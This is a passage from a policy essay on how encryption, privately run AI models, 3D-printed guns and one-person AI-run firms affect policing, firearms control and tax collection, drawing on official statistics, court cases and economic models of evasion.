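The police have good reason to say that they still lose evidence to encryption. Investigators could not read 486 American taps in 2025, and some of those conversations probably concerned crimes they never solved. The loss is clearest for child abuse. Many cases begin with a report from a technology company, and if encryption prevents the company from seeing an image, police may never learn that there is something to investigate. US companies made 36.2 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. A new way of grouping related reports explains part of the fall, but the number of separate incidents also dropped by about seven million. The centre linked this drop partly to Meta's decision to encrypt private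 messages on Facebook by default.

Some official figures have been much too high. The FBI said repeatedly that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. An FBI official, Amy Hess, had already conceded that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015).

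Even with better counts, researchers could not measure the net effect of strong encryption without knowing how many cases police would have solved if nobody used it. That number is hard to estimate, partly because offenders might have said less on their phones without encryption. Smartphones also create evidence that did not exist in the 1980s, such as location histories and years of photographs. Police today probably have more evidence overall than they had before PGP, but they may still have less than they would if smartphones existed without encryption. Each side of the dispute tends to use the comparison that supports its position.

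Police could still investigate crimes after encryption spread, partly because most people kept using intermediaries. They carried phones, bought things with cards and kept photographs on company servers. Adjusting to encryption also took police more than two decades, during which they learned to hack devices and share data across borders.

### Who can break codes

In the operations described so far, police got around the encryption without breaking it. Somebody who could break its mathematics would not need a seized phone or a cooperative company. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying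 mathematics, have "always existed" and pose no immediate threat to the public.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies' findings prompted an NSA warning three days earlier. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

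This is almost the reverse of the Clipper affair. In 1993 a government agency designed the cryptography, and a researcher at a private company found the flaw. Governments once employed many of the world's best codebreakers and could keep discoveries secret, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography. In 2026 two companies made the discoveries, and the US government learned of them because the companies chose to tell it. The NSA may already have known about some of these weaknesses and would be unlikely to say so, but it no longer controls who finds them.

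The US government still had early knowledge, which other governments lacked, of faults in systems used around the world. It got this knowledge through its relations with two American companies, so the state's strength again depended on intermediaries. If a company in another country makes the next discovery, the US may hear about it late or not at all. The joint statement points out that laboratories outside the US are also doing this research.

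Ordinary police would probably gain little from such a weakness. An intelligence agency that could secretly read encrypted messages would be reluctant to reveal that ability in a drug trial, where defence lawyers could ask how the prosecution got its evidence. The advantage is also temporary, because governments and companies are replacing the affected cryptography. Newer standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to resist future quantum computers, use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

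Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. People who run an open-weight model would not have to keep such safeguards. If open-weight models reach the same ability within months or a year or two, individuals could find weaknesses that only governments and a few laboratories can find now. The state would be vulnerable too, because tax records and police communications depend on the same cryptography. Organisations that were slow to replace it would be most exposed, and anyone who had stored intercepted messages could then read them.

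### What an AI company can hand over

Using a closed model through its developer's website leaves a more detailed record than making a telephone call. The company normally has the customer's email address, payment details and the network addresses they connected from, and it usually has the conversations too, at least for a time. Someone planning a crime with a chatbot may have typed out the aim, the obstacles and the names of the people involved.

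Investigators have begun to ask for these records. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known US federal warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. The suspect was running child abuse websites and had told an undercover agent about some of his conversations with ChatGPT. Investigators had already largely identified him by other means.

Companies can also start a case themselves. According to RUSI, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate law enforcement. The company could see many accounts working together, while no victim in one country could have seen the whole operation.

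An AI company that sees a threat may not report it. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided the account did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but imposes no general duty to report other crimes. If companies lowered their thresholds, police would get more warnings, but most would be about people who would never have hurt anyone.

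Records may also be missing when police ask for them. Companies delete old conversations, and some let business customers opt out of storage altogether. Courts can order companies to keep records. In May 2025, a court hearing a copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, an obligation that ended that September. A country that wanted AI companies to keep evidence for police would have to require it, which would somewhat reduce privacy for everyone who asks a chatbot about their health or marriage.

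The evidence available depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who may hold the conversations | Who can identify the user |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| Hosting company for open models | The host, if it stores them | The host |
| Rented server | The user, on the cloud company's machine | The cloud company |
| Home computer | The user, if the software saves them | Nobody, unless police find the computer |

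Police are less likely to get useful evidence from hosting companies than from developers. RUSI notes that hosts often rent their processors from another business. That business will usually know which host rented the processors but not which customer sent a request. A determined offender can also look for a host that keeps few records.

### When the model runs on private hardware

When people run a model at home, the law can no longer reach their use of it through a company. Gomes warns that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards running them unmonitored. The authorities would then have less information than before, much as a British ban on encrypted backups might only move the backups to other software.

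*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that offenders who make child abuse images already prefer open models, because offline use leaves few opportunities for moderation. Hackers could use open models for the same reason. Commentators in Lawfare describe an attacker who relied on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and argue that a locally run model could now automate the work equally well. If the attacker had used one, the conversations that documented the attack would not exist outside the attacker's computer.

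Privately run models also protect people from crime. Lawfare describes a company that used its own copy of an open model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack on its systems. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

RUSI argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use them routinely. Police would then have guidance, technical ability and working relationships with the relevant companies when they need them. Now is a sensible time to do this, since most documented criminal use still involves closed models. How the powers apply depends partly on who counts as a "telecommunications operator".

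The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* defines an operator as anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK or controls a telecommunication system there. Its definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing, which could plausibly cover a conversation with a hosted model. An operator that receives a warrant for "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking a device, must help carry it out if this is reasonably practicable. The Register (2017) points out that the Act places no enforceable duty to assist on anyone else. The state could therefore compel a hosting company that counted as an operator to help, but might be unable to compel a hobbyist who shares an altered model.

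Foreign companies are harder to reach. The UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* extended the definition to some systems outside the UK that other companies use to serve people in Britain. Its wording might cover a foreign cloud company whose machines run models for a hosting company's British customers. The trade association techUK objected that the change extended British powers over companies' global operations and worsened conflicts with other countries' laws. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Those powers would apply to companies, so they would not cover somebody running a downloaded model at home.

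Police can still get a warrant to search the house of someone who runs a model privately, or to hack the computer. In Britain they can also order a suspect to reveal a password, with a prison sentence for refusing. A seized computer may contain the model, saved conversations and whatever the model produced. The site that hosted the model may also have logged the download, and a bank will have a record of the payment for a powerful graphics card. Renting a server leaves an account, a bill and a record of when the machine ran. None of these outside records proves a crime, since thousands of people download the same model and buy the same card.

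These traces mostly help convict a suspect the police have already found, and do little to help find one. This is the main difference from a hosted model, whose provider can notice suspicious activity before anyone complains. Even if investigators could tell from a text which model wrote it, they would still have to work out which of the model's many users had produced it.

### How far the comparison with encryption goes

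Once people have copied PGP or a downloadable model, no one can recall all the copies. The US government couldn't retrieve PGP from foreign computers, and a government that regretted the release of an open model would have the same difficulty. Most users of both are law-abiding, so suppressing either tool to stop the few who aren't would also take it away from many lawful users.

The encryption program PGP ran on an ordinary home computer in 1991 and worked as well there as on a government machine. The best open AI models need far more hardware, so most people who want to use them must still deal with a hosting or cloud company. These companies give police a source of evidence that they never had with PGP, but it will become less useful as smaller models improve.

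Encryption mainly protects what people say or store, whereas a model can write a fraudulent letter or carry out a hacking attack. These acts leave more evidence for police to find. The victim has the letter, and the attacked company has logs of activity on its network. Running the model at home hides the preparation, but the fraudster still has to contact someone and receive the money.

Privately run AI could deprive police of more evidence than encryption did in crimes that used to need a group. EncroChat users had to talk to suppliers, drivers and accountants, and police caught them by reading those conversations. Someone who gets technical advice from a model at home may need fewer accomplices, which leaves fewer people who might inform on him. There may be no messages to intercept or metadata showing who helped. His conversation with the model may be the only record of the plan, and police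 need to identify him before they can look for it.

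## Homemade guns: what 3D printing did to firearms control

The design for a 3D-printed gun is a computer file, so nobody can recall it once people have copied it. The same is true of an encryption program or an open-weight model. But somebody still has to make, load and carry the gun, which gives the police more to look for. When the first printed gun appeared in 2013, its designer predicted that the technology would "break gun control". Police have since found more printed guns almost every year, but most of the guns they recover still come from ordinary factories.

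### What a homemade gun bypasses

Firearms control in the United States depends on licensed businesses. A licensed manufacturer marks each gun with a serial number, and a licensed dealer checks the buyer's criminal record and keeps a record of the sale. These checks have blocked more than five million sales, according to *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws.

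When police recover a gun, they can send its serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that enforces gun law. ATF follows the records from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first buyer. Its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that the agency could name a buyer for about 80 per cent of the guns recovered in 2023. The name is often only a lead, since police had found only 13 per cent of the guns traced to a buyer in 2022 and 2023 in that buyer's possession. Many guns are stolen or sold privately, and federal law doesn't require a background check for sales by occasional private sellers.

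A gun made at home, known as a privately made firearm or ghost gun, doesn't pass through a licensed manufacturer or dealer, so there is usually no serial number, background check or record of sale. Federal law generally lets people make guns for their own use, but they need a licence to make them for sale, and people with serious convictions may not possess any gun. The police can enforce those rules only if they find the gun or its maker.

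Until 2022, the easiest way to get a homemade gun was to buy a kit, a nearly finished gun that the customer completed. Companies sold kits without background checks because federal law did not clearly treat the kits as firearms. A 3D printer, which builds up an object in thin layers from a digital design, removes the need for a kit company.

How much a 3D printer helps someone make an illegal gun depends on which parts the law controls. The United States generally controls only the frame or receiver, the part that carries the serial number. Many European countries also control barrels and other essential parts, so someone who prints a frame there still needs other controlled parts to complete the gun.

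### From the Liberator to the FGC-9

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a Texas law student and the founder of Defense Distributed, published the files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. It fired one shot at a time and broke after a few. Everytown describes the pistol as part of Wilson's project to end the government's ability to enforce laws.

Within days the US State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take the files down, because putting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on other sites.

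Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing, as Daniel Bernstein had about encryption, that the government was restricting speech. The courts refused to let it publish its gun files while the case continued. In 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked the plan. The Commerce Department later took over the controls and generally treats posting such files on the open internet as an export. Doing so illegally can carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Everytown.

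The legal dispute did not keep the designs off the internet. Everytown cites a 2023 survey by Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues, *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, which found more than 1,000 designs in 2,100 places online. Sharing accelerated from 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022.

By then people were also designing guns for users in countries with strict gun laws. The best known is the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun whose initials stand for an obscene slogan against gun control. According to *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* (Dass, 2024), its designer, Jacob Duygu, wanted to get around European law. The gun needs no part that European countries regulate. Duygu died in 2021, but the design has spread among criminals and far-right extremists, and anti-government forces have used it in Myanmar's civil war.

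### What the counts measure

The largest count of homemade guns comes from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms Updates and New Analysis*. For printed guns alone, Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) gives figures that Everytown collected from city police. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (2024), and Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, have each searched news and police reports worldwide for cases. Dass's *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (2025) focuses on those involving young people.

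| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ATF | Privately made firearms of all kinds that US police recovered and submitted for tracing | 1,629 in 2017; 27,490 in 2023 |
| Michigan Public | Printed guns that police recovered at crime scenes in 20 US cities | 32 in 2020; 325 in 2024 |
| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | Reported cases worldwide involving printed guns or parts | 186 from 2014 to August 2023 |
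| Dass (2024) | Reported arrests, raids and discoveries worldwide | 165 from 2013 to March 2024 |
| Dass (2025) | Reported cases worldwide involving people aged 24 or under | At least 80 from 2018 to August 2025 |

ATF's figure, the most quoted, doesn't separate printed guns from those built from kits, which made up the vast majority. Part of the rise also came from police learning to recognise and report homemade guns. But ATF believes that police recover many more of them than they submit for tracing.

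The total also includes conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. ATF counted 2,924 of them in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. The total stayed level between those two years, but without these devices it fell by about a tenth, although ATF's separate breakdown by type lists fewer devices.

Privately made firearms rose from about 0.5 per cent of the 337,903 crime guns that police submitted for tracing in 2017 to about 5.3 per cent of the 515,121 submitted in 2023. Printed guns were a small part of these privately made firearms. New York City police recovered about 400 ghost guns in 2023, of which 33 were printed. The next year they recovered 123 printed guns.

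Many recovered homemade guns are not linked to a shooting. ATF traced 92,702 privately made firearms between 2017 and 2023 and linked them to about 1,700 homicides and attempted homicides and 4,100 other violent offences, a total equal to about 6 per cent of the number of guns. Many of the rest came from illegal possession cases.

The worldwide studies contain even fewer shootings. In 164 of the 186 cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues found, police seized printed guns, parts or equipment and there were no reported shots. Someone fired a gun in only eight. Dass's count of young people also includes eight cases with shots fired, most of them unplanned or accidental.

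About 15 per cent of Dass's 165 cases had links to terrorism, mostly to the far right. Police stopped 19 of 20 far-right cases before anyone fired a printed gun. Accounts differ on the best-known exception, the 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. Dass says the attacker used a partly printed gun, which malfunctioned, but Schaufelbühl and colleagues say early reports of printed guns in the attack were untrue.

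The databases leave out people who print a gun and never attract attention, so these figures don't establish that police catch nearly everyone who prints a gun for an attack. In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people print guns each year and police catch 5 per cent of them one year and 10 per cent the next, the number of cases doubles from 50 to 100 without any more people printing guns. A fall in cases could likewise mean that fewer people are making guns or that they have become better at hiding.

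Arrest counts therefore measure police success as well as use, and news coverage distorts them further. Dass's database grew from 165 cases to 325 in the 17 months to August 2025, but that growth may partly reflect fuller reporting. The American city figures, which come from police records, also rose steeply, which makes the trend more convincing. Attacks are harder to miss than hidden guns, so the small number of known shootings is better evidence that use remains rare.

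### Why printed guns spread slowly

In 2013 politicians called for bans on printed guns and controls on printers. Walther (2014), in *Printing Insecurity?*, argued that existing arms controls were adequate for the time being. Case counts supported this view for several years. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found fewer than ten cases a year worldwide until 2020.

In the United States, most people who wanted an illegal gun had easier ways to get one than printing it. Four large manufacturers made 55 per cent of the crime guns that cities recovered in 2024, according to Everytown (2025). Someone who wanted an untraceable gun could buy a kit, and many kits took no more skill to finish than flat-pack furniture. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence, told Michigan Public that printed guns were spreading fastest where gun laws were strictest.

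Easy access to ordinary guns can't explain the slow start of printed guns in Europe or Australia, where ordinary guns are harder to buy. Early printed guns were a poor substitute because they were unreliable and could injure the person firing them. Later designs work much better, but Dass cautions that making one still takes a lot of time, effort and skill, and that the result depends heavily on the maker. In 2025, a 17-year-old Singaporean who was planning attacks on mosques rejected a suggestion that he print a gun, citing cost and technical problems.

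A gun also needs ammunition, and in Britain and most of Europe people generally need a licence to buy it, so a printer removes only one of the legal barriers. In 2024 police arrested an Italian anarchist for making an FGC-9. He had also tried to make his own ammunition, which suggests that he couldn't easily buy it. This is less of an obstacle in the United States, where most people can buy ammunition without much difficulty.

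Police found some gun makers through the online groups that had helped them print their guns. Beginners asked for advice and showed off their work in forums and chatrooms, and Dass credits monitoring of these groups with stopping several plots. People who sold their guns also risked being reported, because any customer could talk to the police. In 2021, investigators in Wisconsin learned that a man with a felony conviction was making guns in his basement and trading them for methamphetamine. He was later sentenced to 46 months.

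One of the guns in that basement was a plastic pistol that did not set off an airport-standard metal detector. People had feared such a gun since 2013, but ATF describes this as the first documented police seizure of a working one.

### Why cases have risen since 2020

Both the guns and the machines used to make them improved. Two types of gun that followed the Liberator account for most of the growth. The first combines a printed frame with factory-made parts and appeared in 87 of Schaufelbühl and colleagues' cases. The second, which includes the FGC-9, avoids regulated parts. The FGC-9 alone appeared in 46 cases, while almost fully printed guns like the Liberator appeared in only 14.

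Reliable printers now cost as little as $250. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) quotes an industry estimate that the number of printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than three million. Schools have taught many teenagers to use them. Dass suggests that pandemic lockdowns drew people into online gun-making groups, though the main evidence is the timing.

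Europeans have a particular financial reason to print guns. Dass estimates that a black-market gun costs about £5,000 in Europe, while printing one costs a few hundred pounds at most. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found sellers asking €900 to €2,500 for an FGC-9, so some buyers evidently preferred to pay someone else to make one.

Cheap production has even undermined buybacks, which aim to reduce the number of guns by rewarding people who hand them in. One man said an American buyback gave him $21,000 in gift cards for printed guns and parts that had cost him about $50 in materials. The organisers then changed the rules.

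Everytown argues that people turned to printing because new rules had made kits scarce. That may explain some of the recent growth in the United States, but it can't explain the jump in 2021, because the federal rule on kits didn't take effect until August 2022.

### The rule on parts kits

The 2022 rule treats many gun kits as firearms. Sellers must put serial numbers on them and run background checks, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*. People who may legally own guns can still buy a kit and finish it at home.

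The kit business was concentrated in a few companies. Polymer80 made more than 88 per cent of the identifiable ghost guns recovered at US crime scenes between 2017 and 2021. It had effectively closed by 2024 under pressure from lawsuits and the new rule. The Trace (2024), a news organisation that covers gun violence, quotes Pucino as arguing that hobbyists would have kept buying after the rule took effect. The steep drop in sales suggests that many customers wanted to avoid the check or the serial number.

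Ghost gun recoveries fell in many places. California police recovered nearly 11,000 in 2021 and over 23 per cent fewer in 2023. Recoveries of ordinary guns in the state stayed fairly stable, so a general fall in gun crime probably doesn't explain the whole drop. California had also passed its own laws, so it is hard to say how much the federal rule contributed. In Baltimore, recoveries fell from more than 500 in 2022 to 309 in 2024, according to ABC News (2025).

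In Chicago, by contrast, ghost gun recoveries have fallen only slightly, despite the federal rule and a 2022 state law. Police there recovered 455 in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge*. The Tribune (2025) reported about 400 in each of the last few years, and nearly 400 in 2025 by mid-November. Guns already in circulation can last for decades, so even a complete halt to new sales would take years to show its full effect.

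Gun groups challenged the federal rule, pointing out that people may legally build their own guns and that most gun crimes involve ordinary guns. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, finding that at least some kits are firearms under existing law. The case then returned to a Texas court. By July, Wilson was selling a new kit and had asked that court to block enforcement of the rule, according to Michigan Public's *Ghost guns may make a comeback, despite a Supreme Court ruling* (2025).

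Most of the decline in recoveries came before the Supreme Court's decision, while the rule was already in force. Recoveries of Polymer80 guns fell by 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024 in the cities Everytown studied. The number of printed guns rose over the same period, but so far they seem to have replaced only a small part of the kit trade. It increased by 293 across 20 cities between 2020 and 2024, while California's annual recoveries alone had fallen by about 2,500. If the number of printed guns keeps doubling or tripling each year, as Everytown fears, it could eventually cancel out the decline.

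### Laws on files, makers and printers

Singapore and the Australian state of New South Wales ban possessing designs for 3D-printed guns, and Delaware and New Jersey ban distributing such designs. These laws can't remove the files from the internet, but a ban on possession lets police arrest someone before they make a working gun. It also risks punishing people who are only curious.

Other American states require serial numbers on homemade guns or prohibit unlicensed people from printing them. Everytown supports these laws but admits they are extremely hard to enforce, because people make the guns in private with ordinary equipment, so New York and California have turned to the companies that sell the printers.

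New York passed the first law of this kind in May 2026. A panel of experts will set standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and refuses to print close matches. The requirement won't begin before 2029, sixteen years after the Liberator, and could start later if the panel finds the technology isn't ready.

California followed later that year. Udinmwen (2026), in *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*, reports that existing machines are exempt and that the main requirement can't start until ASTM, which publishes technical standards, has acted. Millions of people could therefore keep using printers without blocking software.

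Supporters say the technology exists. A manager at Physna, which develops software for comparing shapes and could profit from the laws, told ABC News that the technology was mature and ready for this use. The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, says "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to change their designs or print elsewhere.

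Getting 3D printers to block gun parts is harder than getting photocopiers to block banknotes, as many already do. Banknotes come in a few fixed designs, and central banks can add marks for machines to recognise. Gun designers have no reason to help printers recognise their designs, and many harmless machine parts are shaped like gun parts.

Because very few people print guns, most of the print jobs that even an accurate filter blocks could be harmless. Suppose 100 of every million jobs are for gun parts, and the filter blocks 90 of them. If it also blocks one in every thousand other jobs, it will stop about 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter would catch more gun parts but also block more work by hobbyists and small manufacturers.

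Privacy depends largely on where the check happens. A printer that checks designs itself need not reveal what its owner makes. If the printer sends each design to a company's server, the company could keep a record of everything its customers print, including unreleased products and medical devices. Police might ask for those records.

A mandatory filter also faces constitutional objections. Gun owners can argue that the right to bear arms includes making them, and designers can argue that the filter restricts lawful expression. A state could reply that it is regulating a commercial product and leaving people free to publish and discuss designs. American courts haven't settled how far that reply would succeed.

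### What printed guns suggest about AI

The American government failed to recall the Liberator's files, but it could still reduce the number of untraceable guns by regulating the companies that sold kits. Most buyers chose the easiest method, and many did not switch to a harder one when it was no longer available. Regulating the companies that host open-weight models might work similarly, since most people who want to use a large model depend on these companies.

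A person with a gun design still needs a machine, materials and ammunition, so the state has more to regulate than it does with a purely digital crime. The closest equivalent to controls on printers is controls on the processors that run AI, and both are hard to apply to machines people already own.

States also had about seven years to respond to printed guns, between the Liberator and designs that worked well enough to attract many users. Open-weight models have recently matched new abilities of closed models within months, so if governments took as long to regulate them, the rules would cover models that people no longer used.

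AI could also reduce beginners' need for advice from other people, which was one of the obstacles that slowed the spread of printed guns. When beginners asked questions in online groups, police had a chance to notice them. Someone who can get competent advice from a model has less reason to join such a group, though they would still need to get ammunition.

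## How taxes are collected, and what small AI-run firms would change

Tax authorities check very few of the returns they receive. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audited 0.3 per cent of individual returns for 2018, according to Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*. Fines are modest too. Even for civil fraud, the IRS adds only 75 per cent of the unpaid tax to the bill.

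By Becker's rule, nearly everyone should cheat on their taxes, because someone who evades $1,000 and has a 0.3 per cent chance of having to pay $1,750 later expects to lose only about $5. Yet the IRS (2024) projected that taxpayers had paid 85 per cent of what they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. Audits brought in $6.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, only about 0.1 per cent of the $5.3 trillion that taxpayers paid, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*.

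Conscience and habit probably explain some of this, but they can't easily explain why people are far more honest about some kinds of income than others.

### Income that someone else reports

Tax authorities learn about most income through third-party reporting, in which someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or bank, sends in the figures. An American employer tells both the IRS and the employee how much it paid, and IRS computers compare the employer's figure with the employee's tax return. An employee who leaves out $5,000 is likely to get a letter even if nobody audits the return. The employer has usually withheld the tax already. In Denmark, officials use third-party reports to fill in much of the return themselves.

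For wages, then, the 0.3 per cent audit rate greatly understates the chance of getting caught. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites an IRS study that found an evasion rate of 56 per cent for personal income with little or no third-party reporting, and less than 5 per cent where such reporting was substantial. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* gives similar, more recent figures for misreporting, about 1 per cent for wages and about 55 per cent for income with little or no third-party reporting.

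Much of that second kind of income belongs to very small businesses. Individuals understated their 2022 tax by a projected $381 billion. Income with little or no reporting accounted for $179 billion of this, including $117 billion from people running their own nonfarm businesses, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in Denmark, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). It used a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Inspectors thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received a letter threatening an audit.

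The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a great deal on income that people reported themselves (0.3 per cent and 37 per cent respectively, according to a 2010 version of the paper). Danes evaded little overall because third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, presumably because people had hidden so little of it.

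The experiment randomised audits and letters but not who had an employer, so people with self-reported income may also differ from other taxpayers in how willing they are to cheat. Auditors also miss some evasion, especially where there are no outside records, so the true difference between the two rates could be larger than measured.

The Danish results also show that higher tax rates led people to evade more, but this effect was small compared with legal avoidance and other changes in behaviour. AI may make legal avoidance more common, since a plumber who could never afford a tax adviser can now ask a chatbot which reliefs apply to his business. Such advice might cost governments more than fraud does, although they can change the law when a relief becomes too expensive.

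Official statistics can't yet show whether AI has changed how much tax people evade. The IRS based its 85 per cent figure largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and projected the results forward, so the rate would have looked steady even if people had begun to cheat more. The agency was due to publish new estimates in autumn 2025 but still hadn't done so by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

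### Why a large payroll is hard to falsify

Third-party reporting works only if the third party tells the truth. An employer and its staff could agree to report half the actual wages and share the tax they saved. If they were all certain to keep the secret, they would save the most by reporting no wages at all.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue that such agreements break down in large firms. A large firm needs accurate records to pay people, plan production and borrow money, so many employees see them. Any one of these employees can reveal the true books, whether after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience, or by accident while talking to an inspector.

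Suppose that each of the N people in a firm, including the owner, has a probability ε of revealing the books. The chance that they all keep quiet is (1 − ε)^N, and the chance that the authorities learn the truth is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The firm must then pay the evaded tax plus a fine, which is a share θ of that tax. For each dollar of tax it evades, the firm saves a dollar now and expects to pay (1 + θ) × [1 − (1 − ε)^N] dollars later. Evasion stops paying once the expected cost reaches a dollar, which happens when

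(1 − ε)^N ≤ θ / (1 + θ).

With a fine of 75 per cent, the right-hand side is about 0.43, so the firm does better by paying its tax once there is at least a 57 per cent chance that somebody reveals the books. That takes about 85 people if each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing them, and about 17 if each has a 5 per cent chance. The table gives the expected cost of evading one dollar of tax.

| People in the firm | 1% chance that each one talks | 5% chance that each one talks |
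|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| 5 | $0.09 | $0.40 |
| 20 | $0.32 | $1.12 |
| 100 | $1.11 | $1.74 |

The probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent are illustrations. The formula also assumes that employees decide independently, which is doubtful in a family business, where 20 cousins might all protect the same secret. A firm can also limit how many people know. In a version of the model where only those who take part in the cheating know about it, a large firm can still hide the pay of a few top earners, but the hidden pay is a shrinking share of its total pay as it grows. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez compare this with illegal corporate tax shelters, which only a few accountants may understand.

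Governments can also pay whistleblowers to report tax cheating. If the reward is a share δ of the money recovered, cheating can't last in a firm of more than 1/δ people, because at least one of them would gain more from the reward than from staying in the scheme. The United States offers 15 to 30 per cent, which would limit cheating to firms of at most six people at the lower rate and three at the higher. But this reward is for cases involving more than $2 million, and most very small firms don't owe that much.

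The evidence on firm size fits the model. Random audits of Danish firms showed that evasion fell steeply with the number of employees. Across countries, governments collect more tax where more people work in firms with at least ten employees. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez examined the history of 14 rich countries, where taxes typically took less than 10 per cent of national income until about a century ago and now take 35 to 50 per cent. All the growth came from taxes that rely on third-party information, such as income tax and value-added tax (VAT). But rich countries also have more banks and better-trained officials, so the comparison between countries doesn't show how much large firms contributed on their own.

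### Firms with fewer witnesses

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez did not consider AI, but their model implies that a firm which replaces staff with AI agents has more reason to evade tax, because fewer people could reveal its books at the same turnover. For example, a design agency with 20 people, each with a 5 per cent chance of revealing the evasion, expects to lose $1.12 for every dollar of tax it evades, so it pays its taxes. If AI lets two people do the same work, the expected loss falls to 17 cents and evasion becomes profitable.

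A one-person firm has no employees who could report the owner for evading tax. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez show that if the authorities can learn of evasion only from someone inside the firm, no system of fines and rewards can make such an owner file an honest return.

Their account of how governments grew also assumes that new technology favours larger firms. The highest tax rate a government can enforce depends on how much a firm would lose by staying small enough to evade tax. If, to use invented figures, each person in such a firm produces 60 per cent as much as a person in a large firm, staying small and paying no tax is worthwhile only when the tax rate is above 40 per cent. If AI raises the small firm's productivity to 80 per cent of the large firm's, evasion is worthwhile at any rate above 20 per cent.

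Replacing staff with AI also changes the kind of taxable income. Part of what the agency used to pay in wages goes to AI suppliers, which are large and keep proper books. The rest becomes the owner's profit, unless competition forces the owner to lower prices. Income would therefore move from wages, which people report almost perfectly, to business profits, which they report much less accurately.

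Very small firms seem to be multiplying. Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026) cites data from the payment company Stripe showing that the number of one-person businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with more than $10 million nearly tripled. One man founded a company in California in December 2025 and had 10,000 paying customers by the following summer without ever hiring anyone. AI answers his email, writes and repairs code, and issues refunds.

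The share of start-ups founded by one person also rose from 23.7 per cent in 2019 to 36.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to Carta figures in Huxiu's *AI时代一人公司崛起* (2026). In the United States, people filed 5.6 million applications to start businesses in 2025. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) reports that growth since ChatGPT's launch has been strongest in the industries most exposed to AI.

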